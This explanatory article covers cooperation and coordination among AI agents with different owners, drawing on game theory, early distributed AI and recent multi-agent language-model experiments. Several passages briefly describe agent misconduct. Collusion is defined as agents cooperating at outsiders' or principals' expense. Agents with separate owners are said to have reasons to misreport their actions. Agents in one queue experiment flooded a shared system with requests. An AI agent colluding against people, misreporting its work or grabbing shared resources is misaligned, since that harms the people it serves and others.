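# Cooperation among AI agents without a common controller, and its relation to machine ethics

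## Agents, multiagent systems and what it means to have no common controller

AI agents are programs that act for people and organisations, such as by buying, scheduling, writing code or driving. As their number grows, more of them operate alongside other agents, and often no single program or owner directs the whole group. Research on cooperation among AI agents concerns how such a group can reach results that serve all the people its agents act for. Machine ethics studies how to make machines behave morally and what that requires. The two subjects overlap because agents can work together smoothly and still hurt people who have no agent in the group.

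In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic had AI agents buy and sell goods for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company's language model, Claude, interviewed each employee about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what price. The company turned each employee's answers into instructions for a separate Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and bargained in a chat channel without human intervention. In one exchange, the seller's agent suggested about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike, the buyer's agent mentioned the state of the tires and offered $55, and they agreed on $65. In the run whose deals people honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods.

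An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Chess engines and self-driving cars both fit this definition. In a language-model agent, a large language model connected to tools or to other agents makes the choices. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government, also require a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. They do not count a chatbot as an agent if it answers one question and stops. They use words like "negotiate" and "collude" to describe patterns of behaviour, without implying human-like intent.

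The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In the Anthropic market, each employee was a principal. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), who propose *MPAC*, a protocol for agents with different owners, add that the agent is accountable to its principal. A multiagent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another's results. They can do so through messages, prices or even an office calendar in which two people's assistants both make bookings, so a multiagent system can arise without anyone planning it. The agents can also share the same design. Every agent in the run that counted was a copy of the same Claude model, but they were 69 separate agents because each had its own instructions and its own record of events.

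### Two senses of "no common controller"

"No common controller" can mean that no single decision-maker directs the agents while they run, or that no single principal owns them all, and either can be true without the other.

According to Reid and colleagues, commercial coding tools already use a manager agent that splits up a programming task and starts worker agents on the parts. Such a group has a common controller in both senses, because the manager directs the workers and all the agents work for one customer.

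Now take a firm that owns two hundred warehouse robots, each steering by its own sensors and by signals from its neighbours. The owner is common but nothing directs the fleet as it runs. Engineers have good reasons to build things like this, since a central computer would have to hear from every robot all the time, and the whole fleet would stop if it broke. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give similar reasons for a single principal to use many agents: one agent in charge of everything may face an intractable problem, and several agents can carry on when one fails. (They also describe actual automated warehouses as highly controlled, so the free-roaming swarm is somewhat idealised.)

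The purchasing agents of rival firms bidding for the same freight capacity have neither a common director nor a common owner. The same is true of self-driving cars of different makers on one road. The two cases differ in how closely the parties' interests align, which will be important later. The cars' interests nearly coincide because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, a collision harms both far more than either could gain from risky overtaking. The rival firms both gain from an orderly market, but each would like the cheap capacity for itself.

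| | One principal owns all the agents | Different principals own them |
|---|---|---|
| **A central decision-maker directs them while they run** | Manager agent directing sub-agents | Agents that submit to a shared coordinator come closest |
| **No central decision-maker** | Robot swarm owned by one firm | Agents of rival firms in a market; cars of different makers on a road |

The top-right cell is an unusual case. Qian and colleagues imagine two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents both have full access to the same code. Alice's agent sets out to fix a security bug in two files while Bob's agent starts reorganising the same two files and a third. Under the stricter version of their protocol, each agent must announce its intentions, and no change takes effect until a coordinator program authorises it. The coordinator is only partly a controller, because it can hold up an agent's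 work but does not choose the agent's goals.

The two absences have different consequences. When two robots in the swarm block each other, their owner can change the program. When Alice's agent and Bob's agent disagree, nobody has the authority to decide for both. According to Qian and colleagues, the remaining options are for the principals to agree, to apply a policy they settled beforehand, or to go to an arbiter both accept. Separate ownership also affects trust, because an agent with a different owner may have a reason to misreport what it has done. Reid and colleagues base their framework on ownership, distinguishing systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept shared rules, and open settings such as the public internet, where no governing body exists.

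By that standard, the Anthropic market is a less pure case than it looks. The employees had different interests, but one company wrote every agent's instructions, ran the channel and could have halted trading at any moment. Purer cases were still uncommon in 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a funding call from that year, says that most existing multiagent deployments are teams under a single principal and that systems with many principals are only beginning to appear. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes products that negotiate with suppliers for a retailer, but the suppliers do not necessarily have agents of their own. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market with agents on both sides because, when it appeared, real agents mostly stood in for humans on only one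 side. A good deal of what researchers know about the bottom-right cell therefore comes from simulations and experiments.

### From shared goals to separate ones

Distributed artificial intelligence took shape in the 1970s as a way to spread one problem over many machines, and its early researchers assumed that the machines would help each other. Durfee and Rosenschein, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a well-known method from this period, the Contract Net. An agent with a task to hand out announces it, each eligible agent replies with an honest estimate of how well it could do the job, and the best bidder gets the task. No payment is involved. In another project, a network of sensing stations combined local maps of passing vehicles into one large map.

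Shared goals did not guarantee good results even there. In the Contract Net, an important task could go unclaimed because the agents suited to it were busy with work that others could have done. But these failures came from timing and limited information, and the designer could fix them by changing the agents.

In the 1980s some researchers stopped assuming that agents would be helpful. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1984) formally modeled communication and promises between agents to show how communication could resolve conflicts. Borrowing from economics and game theory, researchers in this area assumed only that each agent pursues its own benefit, then worked out when a group of such agents behaves well. For a time "multi-agent systems" referred only to this research, as opposed to "distributed problem solving", but the term now covers both.

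Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, distinguishes distributed problem solving from open systems. In distributed problem solving, a single body can shape the preferences of all the agents at design time. In an open system, agents from many designers can enter and leave, so nobody has that power, and people can at most choose rules under which self-interested agents will act well. The lecture's example is a telephone that collects bids from rival carriers each time someone dials a long-distance number. Suppose MCI can carry the call for 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, MCI can gain by guessing its rivals' limits and asking for more, perhaps 21 cents. It may then lose the call to AT&T although it was the cheapest carrier. Paying the winner the second-lowest bid instead removes this incentive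 without anyone reprogramming MCI's computer. MCI then does best to bid its true 18 cents, for which it gets 20, because a higher bid cannot raise its payment and might lose it the call, while a lower bid could only win it extra calls at a loss.

Durfee and Rosenschein doubted that the line between the two kinds of system is sharp. An observer cannot tell them apart by watching the agents, since well-meaning agents also get in each other's way. Durfee and Rosenschein also could not say how much common design would turn an open system into a centrally designed one.

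Language-model agents have made that question harder. Rosenschein and Zlotkin pictured engineers from IBM, Apple and other firms agreeing on rules for a narrow task such as scheduling, then each firm programming its own strategy. The agents in the Anthropic market had no negotiation protocol and bargained in ordinary English over anything from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Their strategies also came only partly from their principals. Some employees asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness, yet aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, on the price buyers paid, or on the price sellers got once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. The choice of model did matter. In the parallel runs that mixed a stronger and a weaker version of Claude, the same broken bike sold for $65 when the stronger one was selling and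 $38 when the weaker one was. This was one pilot with volunteers from a single company, in a market that was not set up to be especially competitive. Still, it suggests that agents with different principals can get much of their behavior from one developer, a case the older classification does not obviously cover. Such agents also carry a risk that Reid and colleagues stress, which is that a flaw in a widely used model can appear in every copy at once.

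### Payoffs, dominance and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory supplies the vocabulary for what happens when principals differ. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for an agent, or for the principal behind it. Suppose that two network operators have agreed to carry each other's overflow traffic, and that an agent on each side controls the routing. Each operator earns 1 from its own network alone. Relief for its overflow is worth another 2, and carrying the other's overflow costs it 1. To cooperate is to carry the traffic as agreed. To defect, which in general means taking the action that benefits oneself at the group's expense, is to drop it quietly. The sums give the table that game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma, with the first agent's payoff first in each cell:

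| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so the first agent does not need to predict what the second will do. One action dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other agents do. (Honest bidding in the second telephone auction is dominant in a slightly weaker sense, because it never does worse than another bid and sometimes does better.) The table is symmetrical, so defection dominates for the second agent too. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 2 each by cooperating.

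That outcome is also an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An agent that switched to cooperation by itself would get 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. A situation like this, with two or more agents, is called a social dilemma because each agent does better by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

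A central decision-maker who wanted the largest total would pick the top-left cell, which is worth 4 to the pair, against 3 or 2 elsewhere. A common principal would instead change the payoffs. If one company owned both networks and each agent worked for the company's total, cooperating would yield 4 rather than 3 when the other agent cooperated, and 3 rather than 2 when it defected, so cooperation would dominate. This holds only if the agents work for the total. If the company scored each routing agent on its own network's earnings, the dilemma would return. Without either kind of controller, cooperation needs some other support, such as repeated dealings or enforceable promises.

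Not all encounters between agents are dilemmas. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) sorts them by how closely the agents' payoffs rise and fall together, from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict. If two agents have two actions each and their payoffs only rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games. In the overwhelming majority of these, the agents have at least some interest in common.

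Writers in the field use the words for joint action loosely, so this section defines them. Coordination is choosing actions that fit together when the agents want the same or compatible outcomes, as when two cars both keep to the right. Cooperation is acting for joint benefit when an agent could gain by not doing so, as the routing agents do if they both carry the traffic. Collusion is cooperation among agents at the expense of people outside the group or against their principals' legitimate instructions. If the three telephone carriers' computers all held their bids at 30 cents and shared out the calls, they would be cooperating with each other, since any one of them could win every call by bidding lower. But the caller would pay 30 cents a minute instead of 20, and the carriers' payoffs would not include that loss.

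## Coordination when agents want the same outcome

Two robots meet head-on in a warehouse aisle. Both need to get past, and neither minds which side it takes. They pass cleanly if each keeps to its own right, or if each keeps to its own left. Scoring a clean pass as 1 for each robot and a blocked aisle as 0 gives this table:

| | Second robot keeps right | Second robot keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
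| **First robot keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither action dominates, because each robot does best by choosing the same side as the other. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, since neither robot gains by deviating alone. The payoffs do not favor either equilibrium, and if each robot chose a side by tossing a coin, they would block each other half the time.

Other coordination problems require agents to do different things. Two robots should not fetch the same shelf, and two programs should not transmit on one channel at the same time. Copies of a single language model tend to be good at choosing the same action and bad at choosing different ones, which explains many of the experimental results in this area.

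A central controller could solve both kinds of problem by giving orders. Without one, agents can bid for each job as it comes up, obey rules their designers agreed on beforehand, or pick up habits from one another.

### Bidding for jobs

The Contract Net is an early method in which helpful machines bid for tasks through a fixed series of messages. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) calls the machine that hands out a task the manager and the machine that carries it out the contractor. These roles are temporary, and a machine can be the manager for some tasks while it is a contractor for others. A contractor can also split up its task and hand out the pieces in the same way.

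The manager's announcement contains a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline. Each idle machine compares the announcements it qualifies for and bids on the task that suits it best. The manager ranks the bids and sends the winner an award, along with the data it needs to start. When the contractor finishes, it sends back a report.

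Suppose two packing stations in a warehouse each need a shelf brought over at once, and three robots are idle. The table shows how many minutes each robot would need from its current position.

| | Shelf A, for the north station | Shelf B, for the south station |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | 4 | 5 |
| **Robot 2** | 6 | 12 |
| **Robot 3** | 9 | 10 |

The north station announces its task first and asks every robot with a lift to bid the number of minutes it would need. The bids are 4, 6 and 9, and Robot 1 wins with the lowest. The south station then announces shelf B. Under Smith's rules only idle robots bid, so Robot 1 does not. The other two bid 12 and 10, and Robot 3 wins. The two jobs take 14 minutes of robot time, and the second shelf arrives after 10 minutes.

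A planner who could see the whole table would have sent Robot 2 for shelf A and Robot 1 for shelf B. That takes 11 minutes of robot time, and both shelves arrive within 6 minutes. The stations miss this assignment because each one ranks the bids for its own task and has no information about what the other will soon need.

In exchange, no single breakdown can stop the bidding. If Robot 1 fails on the way, the north station gets no report, so it announces the task again and gives it to Robot 2. A new robot can join by listening for announcements and sending bids, without anyone first telling the other machines about it.

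Smith's example was a network of sensors that tracks vehicles. The processing machines favored contractors that were well spread over the area and carried different types of sensor, while the sensor stations favored the nearest processor, to keep communication reliable. All of them served one overall goal, but each evaluated offers from its own position, and a contract required both sides to select each other.

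In Smith's scheme, a manager whose task gets no bids can ask the other machines to reply at once, saying whether they are busy, are ineligible or rank another task higher. The manager can then wait, relax its conditions or do the job itself. When most machines are busy, idle ones can instead advertise themselves to managers. Smith thought the scheme worked best for problems that break into fairly independent parts, because contractors then rarely need to consult each other.

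Researchers have recently revived bidding, with language models in place of sensor stations. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial marketplace in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Over time the agents took on specialized roles, and in several tasks a group of limited agents did better than a more powerful system working alone. Unlike the Contract Net, this system uses payments, which help agents learn when their contributions are useful.

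### Rules fixed in advance

Two robots about to collide may not have time to exchange bids. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, looked for a way to avoid most negotiation. One of their examples was a project to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building at Stanford. Different members of the department would program the robots, so no one person would control them all. If the robots negotiated over every encounter, they might have to negotiate at every step.

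They proposed a social law, a restriction that every programmer accepts in advance and can rely on the others to accept too. If all the robots keep to the right of the path, for example, they avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages.

A law can be too strict. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision but leave the robots useless. Shoham and Tennenholtz studied this trade-off on an n-by-n grid, where a robot already moving takes one unit of time to reach a neighboring cell.

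Their first traffic law is for robots that cannot sense each other. Every robot must keep moving along one fixed loop that passes through all the cells, so it has no choice about how to move. Since the robots all go the same way at the same speed, they never collide, and each one eventually reaches every cell. But on a 10-by-10 grid the loop has 100 cells, so a robot that needs the cell just behind it has to travel 99 steps.

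A better law is possible if robots can detect others in adjacent cells. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes a route through the blocks between the streets. When the grid is large compared with the number of robots, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n steps. A trip of n steps can therefore take about three times as long as on an empty grid. On a large grid, this is still far faster than following the loop, and each robot can choose its destinations and the order in which it visits them.

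Shoham and Tennenholtz then defined a useful law for any group of agents. The designers list the situations that an agent may need to reach, such as standing at a particular loading bay. A law is useful if an agent that obeys it always has a plan that will take it from any of these situations to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. Adding a restriction makes the other agents more predictable, so an agent can be surer of what its own actions will achieve, but it also leaves the agent with fewer actions to choose from.

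Finding a useful law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete in general, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. But the designers only have to do it once, before the agents start work. The search is also manageable when an agent's state consists of a few separate parts, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few rules affect each part.

The guarantees hold only if every agent obeys. For the keep-right rule this is a mild assumption, since a robot that keeps left among robots that keep right mostly blocks its own way. Obedience is harder to assume when robots must wait at a junction, because a robot in a hurry might gain by pushing in. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much damage disobedient agents could do. They also pointed out that designers cannot always work out a law beforehand, because the designers may not know which agents will turn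 up. They asked whether agents could settle on a law by trial and error.

### Conventions that arise by imitation

A convention is a shared pattern of behavior that each agent follows because the others do. Groups of language-model agents can form conventions that no designer chose, and in some experiments they did so without any reason to agree.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each group consisted of copies of one model and began evenly split between two meaningless options, k and z. At each step the experimenters picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current options, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The prompt did not ask them to agree, and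 they got no reward for doing so.

The options had to be meaningless because the models strongly preferred "yes" to "no" when those were the labels. The experimenters also swapped the labels k and z at random to cancel any small preference. Rewording the prompt made little difference to the more advanced models, though the original wording called the other agents "friends", which might seem to invite conformity.

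In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved toward agreement but did not reach it within the allotted average of ten turns per agent.

A single formula describes most of this behavior. Let m be the lead of option k, meaning the number of agents that support k minus the number that support z, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when all support z, to 1, when all support k. The probability that an agent chooses k on its turn is

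P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. If β is very large, it always joins the larger side.

In a group of 50 where 30 agents support k and 20 support z, m is 0.2. If β is 3, then βm is 0.6, tanh(0.6) is about 0.54, and the next agent chooses k with probability 0.77. Since only 60 percent of the group supports k, the lead will tend to grow. If one supporter of z switches, m rises to 0.24 and the next agent chooses k with probability 0.81. An early lead that arose by chance can grow in this way until the whole group agrees.

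When β is 1, the same lead of 0.2 gives a probability of just under 0.60. That is no more than k's existing share, so the lead does not grow. β = 1 is therefore a threshold, and small majorities fade below it.

Complete agreement requires a higher β, because some agents may still stray after nearly everyone has agreed. When all the others support k, an agent chooses z with a probability of roughly e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number who stray falls below one when β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of N. De Marzo and colleagues derived this second threshold by a more careful argument. It is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000. Between the two thresholds, most of the group agrees but a few dissenters keep appearing.

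Physicists have long used the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. In AlphaGalileo's press release about the published study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo says all the models followed this formula. An earlier version of the paper excludes GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities.

For most of the models, β fell as the group grew, while the β needed for complete agreement rose. The size at which the two meet is the limit for a group to agree in a reasonable time. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the level needed at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested, so its limit is unknown. A group larger than the limit can still agree by chance, but the expected time to agreement grows exponentially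 with group size. When De Marzo and colleagues let a group of 150 Llama agents split every time it failed to agree, it broke into smaller and smaller groups until these were stable.

More capable models generally had higher limits. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact limits are of little use for judging current models. If the trend has continued, current models probably have higher limits.

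Researchers disagree about why large groups fail. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the experiment with six models and found that agents followed a strong majority perfectly at every group size, but responded worse to narrow majorities as the list grew longer. On this account, the agents would follow the majority if they could tell which side was ahead. But De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences in the models' ability to count items in lists of different lengths, and concluded that the effect depends on the social setting of the prompt. Giving each agent the totals instead of a list would help settle the question.

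The experiment lacks most of what people mean by working together. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that it does not show that the agents understood each other, learned from each other or intended to cooperate. There was no correct answer, and nothing depended on the result. De Marzo told Öz that "a basic ingredient is in place", but that this does not mean agents can already work together on complex tasks. The agents' agreement isn't even coordination in the strict sense, since there was no outcome for them to want. The formula is not evidence that they intended to agree, because it fits atoms in a magnet equally well.

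Öz is also cautious about the comparison with people, who are often said to maintain stable social groups of roughly 150 to 300. That limit is disputed, and it concerns relationships, which are very different from a list of letters.

### Conventions learned in pairs

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had agents play a matching game. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

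At first the agents mostly failed to match. Then one letter became more common until the whole group used it. With three of the four models, this happened within about 15 rounds of games per agent, and it also happened in groups of up to 200. So a convention can spread through a group even if no member ever sees the whole group.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no measurable preference. Ashery and colleagues traced one such case with Llama 3.1 70B and the letters Q and M. On its first turn, an agent picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. Averaged over the most likely histories, agents still picked both letters about equally often on the second turn, but they picked M 56 percent of the time on the third.

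The difference came from how the model reacted to particular histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85 percent of the time. With the letters reversed, it went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. The model had this preference all along, but a test without any history could not reveal it.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended this work to pairs of words with social meanings and to much larger groups. They measured how each model responds to every possible memory of the game and used the results to simulate groups. Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that individual agents already had, and sometimes created a new one. With the pair "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for two others, although individual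 agents of all four began with nearly the same tendencies.

Larger groups were also more predictable. With one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the favored word in 60 percent of runs with 3 members, 72 percent with 10, 98 percent with 100, and practically all runs with 1,000. Chance can lead a small group to settle on the less favored word, but random fluctuations average out as groups get larger.

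This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that large groups fail to agree, because the settings differ. De Marzo's agents had to read a list of the whole group's choices, which gets longer as the group grows. In the pair game, an agent sees only its own last five rounds, however large the group is. The pair game also has rewards and memory, so the comparison does not isolate the feature that makes the difference.

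Enough dissenting agents can also overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter to a group that had already settled on one. The added agents had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the group to convert the rest, depending on the model and on which letter was established.

### Groups with work to do

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when groups of Claude agents had real work to divide, as well as experiments on pricing, conflicting instructions and shared information. The first task was to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. This suits a group because each agent can search without waiting for the others, much like the independent tasks Smith had in mind.

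Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, their own virtual computers and a shared forum. It let them choose where to look for flaws and asked them to review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and genuine. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code. Anthropic measured computation in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

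With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with about 3 for the independent agents. But roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core directories, where the independent agents could not search. Within the core directories, the group found about 5 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis.

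The group had both a forum and the freedom to search anywhere, and the freedom alone may account for much of its lead. The experiment therefore does not show that talking to each other made the agents more efficient. Testing a group with the same freedom but no forum would have separated the two effects. The agents still showed signs of useful coordination, building their own tools and coming to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. However, the group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

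The second task was much harder to split up. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Programmers on a shared project submit each change as a pull request, which becomes part of the product only when someone merges it. If two agents rewrite the same lines in different ways, their requests conflict. Anthropic tracked the share of requests that the agents merged and how much they worked on files that other agents had also written.

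| Model | Requests merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, with a steep fall as groups grew | Agents changed the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little, as the typical agent kept to its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | More than the others, though still at a low level |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests and the Opus 4.6 agents 980, and they left most of them unresolved. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by staying apart, much as vehicles do under a strict traffic law. This is a disadvantage when the parts of a program depend on each other. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got their changes merged.

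All the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people, were hard to learn and had baffling interfaces. So a high merge rate shows that agents can avoid getting in each other's way, but not that they can make something good together. It also made little difference, at least with these models, whether Anthropic simply told the agents to form teams, prescribed the types of team, or appointed one agent as chief executive to assign work to the others.

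The worst failure came in an experiment with a queue. Agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Taking turns would have served all the agents better, but an agent that waited while the rest kept asking might never have got a slot. The queue was therefore partly a social dilemma, as well as a failure to divide up a resource.

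Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules for such situations. Whether they would use it well depends on their instructions and the model.

### Similar agents and shared errors

The agents in the queue had the same model and similar instructions, so they arrived at the same bad idea. Anthropic repeatedly saw agents make matching choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at once, 18 of them each created a separate line of development and named it "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

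If the agents had been trying to pick the same name without talking, 18 out of 30 would have been an impressive result. Agents with the same training and the same information tend to find the same option obvious, so they don't have to negotiate. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose any letter of the alphabet, the groups always settled on A because nearly every agent started with it. This tendency is a handicap when agents need different names, jobs or turns in a queue.

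It also undermines the idea of consulting several agents to catch the mistakes of one. A second opinion helps only if the second agent tends to be wrong on different questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured to what extent copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, tended to be wrong on different questions. The agents bet on which of two answers to a question was correct, in a market whose prices combined their judgments.

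The correlation between two agents' errors, written ρ, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. Begin and colleagues used a standard formula to convert it into the number of independent forecasters that N agents are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The measured ρ was about 0.70, which makes ten agents worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding more agents barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. The market of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent for one agent alone, and neither were markets of 20 and 40.

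Part of the cause seems to be preference optimization, which makes models more helpful by training them toward answers that people or other models rate more highly. Begin and colleagues compared the model Tulu 3 before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Their questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the agents look more alike than they would on other subjects.

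Using different models helps only up to a point. Across four families of small models, Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40, so ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87 percent of them chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, so correct models were often outvoted.

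*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These figures are harder to interpret because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, whether the forecaster is a human or a machine. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

All these agents could make the same mistake without ever communicating. Imitation adds a second route, since an agent that would have chosen well by itself may follow others that have not. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended the majority-force formula to options that models do have opinions about. They added a number h for the model's own preference:

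P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2, a mild preference for the first option. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first option 69 percent of the time. If 95 percent of the group already supports the second option, m is −0.9 and the agent chooses the first only 6 percent of the time. That is close to the 5 percent who already support the first option, so the group stays where it is, even though every member would favor the first option in an evenly divided group.

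De Marzo and colleagues observed this with the model Gemma 3 27B and two positions on how to classify gender. Groups of 50 agents that started evenly divided settled on "gender self-identification". When 90 percent of the agents started with "biological sex classification", almost every group settled on that instead. The starting majority made no difference when the model's own preference was strong enough. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always settled on renewable energy, whatever their starting point. The researchers call the first result collective misalignment, meaning that the group departed from the position it would otherwise reach, not that either position is harmful.

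Designers can reduce shared errors by making agents less alike. In Begin and colleagues' tests, mixing two model families lowered the correlation most. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. But diversity could make conventions harder to establish. Flint and colleagues' models favored different words, but each group could still agree because its members were all copies of one model. Neither they nor Ashery and colleagues tested groups that mixed models with different preferences.

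## Cooperation when each agent gains by not cooperating

A convention holds because an agent that departs from it alone makes itself worse off. But the two routing agents that have agreed to carry each other's overflow traffic each gain by breaking the deal, whatever the other does. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while an agent that defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.

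Talking beforehand does not solve this, because a promise does not change the payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four arrangements that do change which choice is rational: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Under all four, agents can still defect, and nobody adds money from outside.

### Repetition

Suppose the routing agents face the same choice every day, and after each day the arrangement continues for another with probability δ. Both agents follow a rule called grim trigger. They cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect forever.

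An agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 a day, so its expected total is 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects today gets 3 today and 1 on every later day, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The defector gains 1 today and loses 1 on each later day. When δ is 1/2, it can expect one later day. When δ is 0.8, it can expect four, which makes cooperation worth 10 and defection 7.

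The agents will cooperate only if they don't know which day will be the last. If they knew, both would defect on that day, since there would be no later cooperation to lose. They would then have no reason to cooperate on the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If one agent always defects, the other can do no better than defect too, so permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, explain that repeated games usually have a vast number of equilibria, so each agent has to guess which one the others are playing. They also point out that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once.

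### Reputation

Suppose each agent meets a different partner every day. The victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so it may have no chance to retaliate. Later partners can retaliate instead if they know what the defector did. This is indirect reciprocity, in which agents treat a partner according to how it has treated others.

An agent that sees only its partner's past moves cannot always tell whether the partner cheated or was punishing a cheat. For example, agent C defects on an agent that has always cooperated. The next day, agent B meets C and defects to punish it. On the third day, agent A meets B and sees only that B has just defected. If A defects to be safe, B is worse off for having punished C, and agents in B's position may learn not to punish cheats. A can avoid this mistake if it also sees who B's partner was and what that partner had done before.

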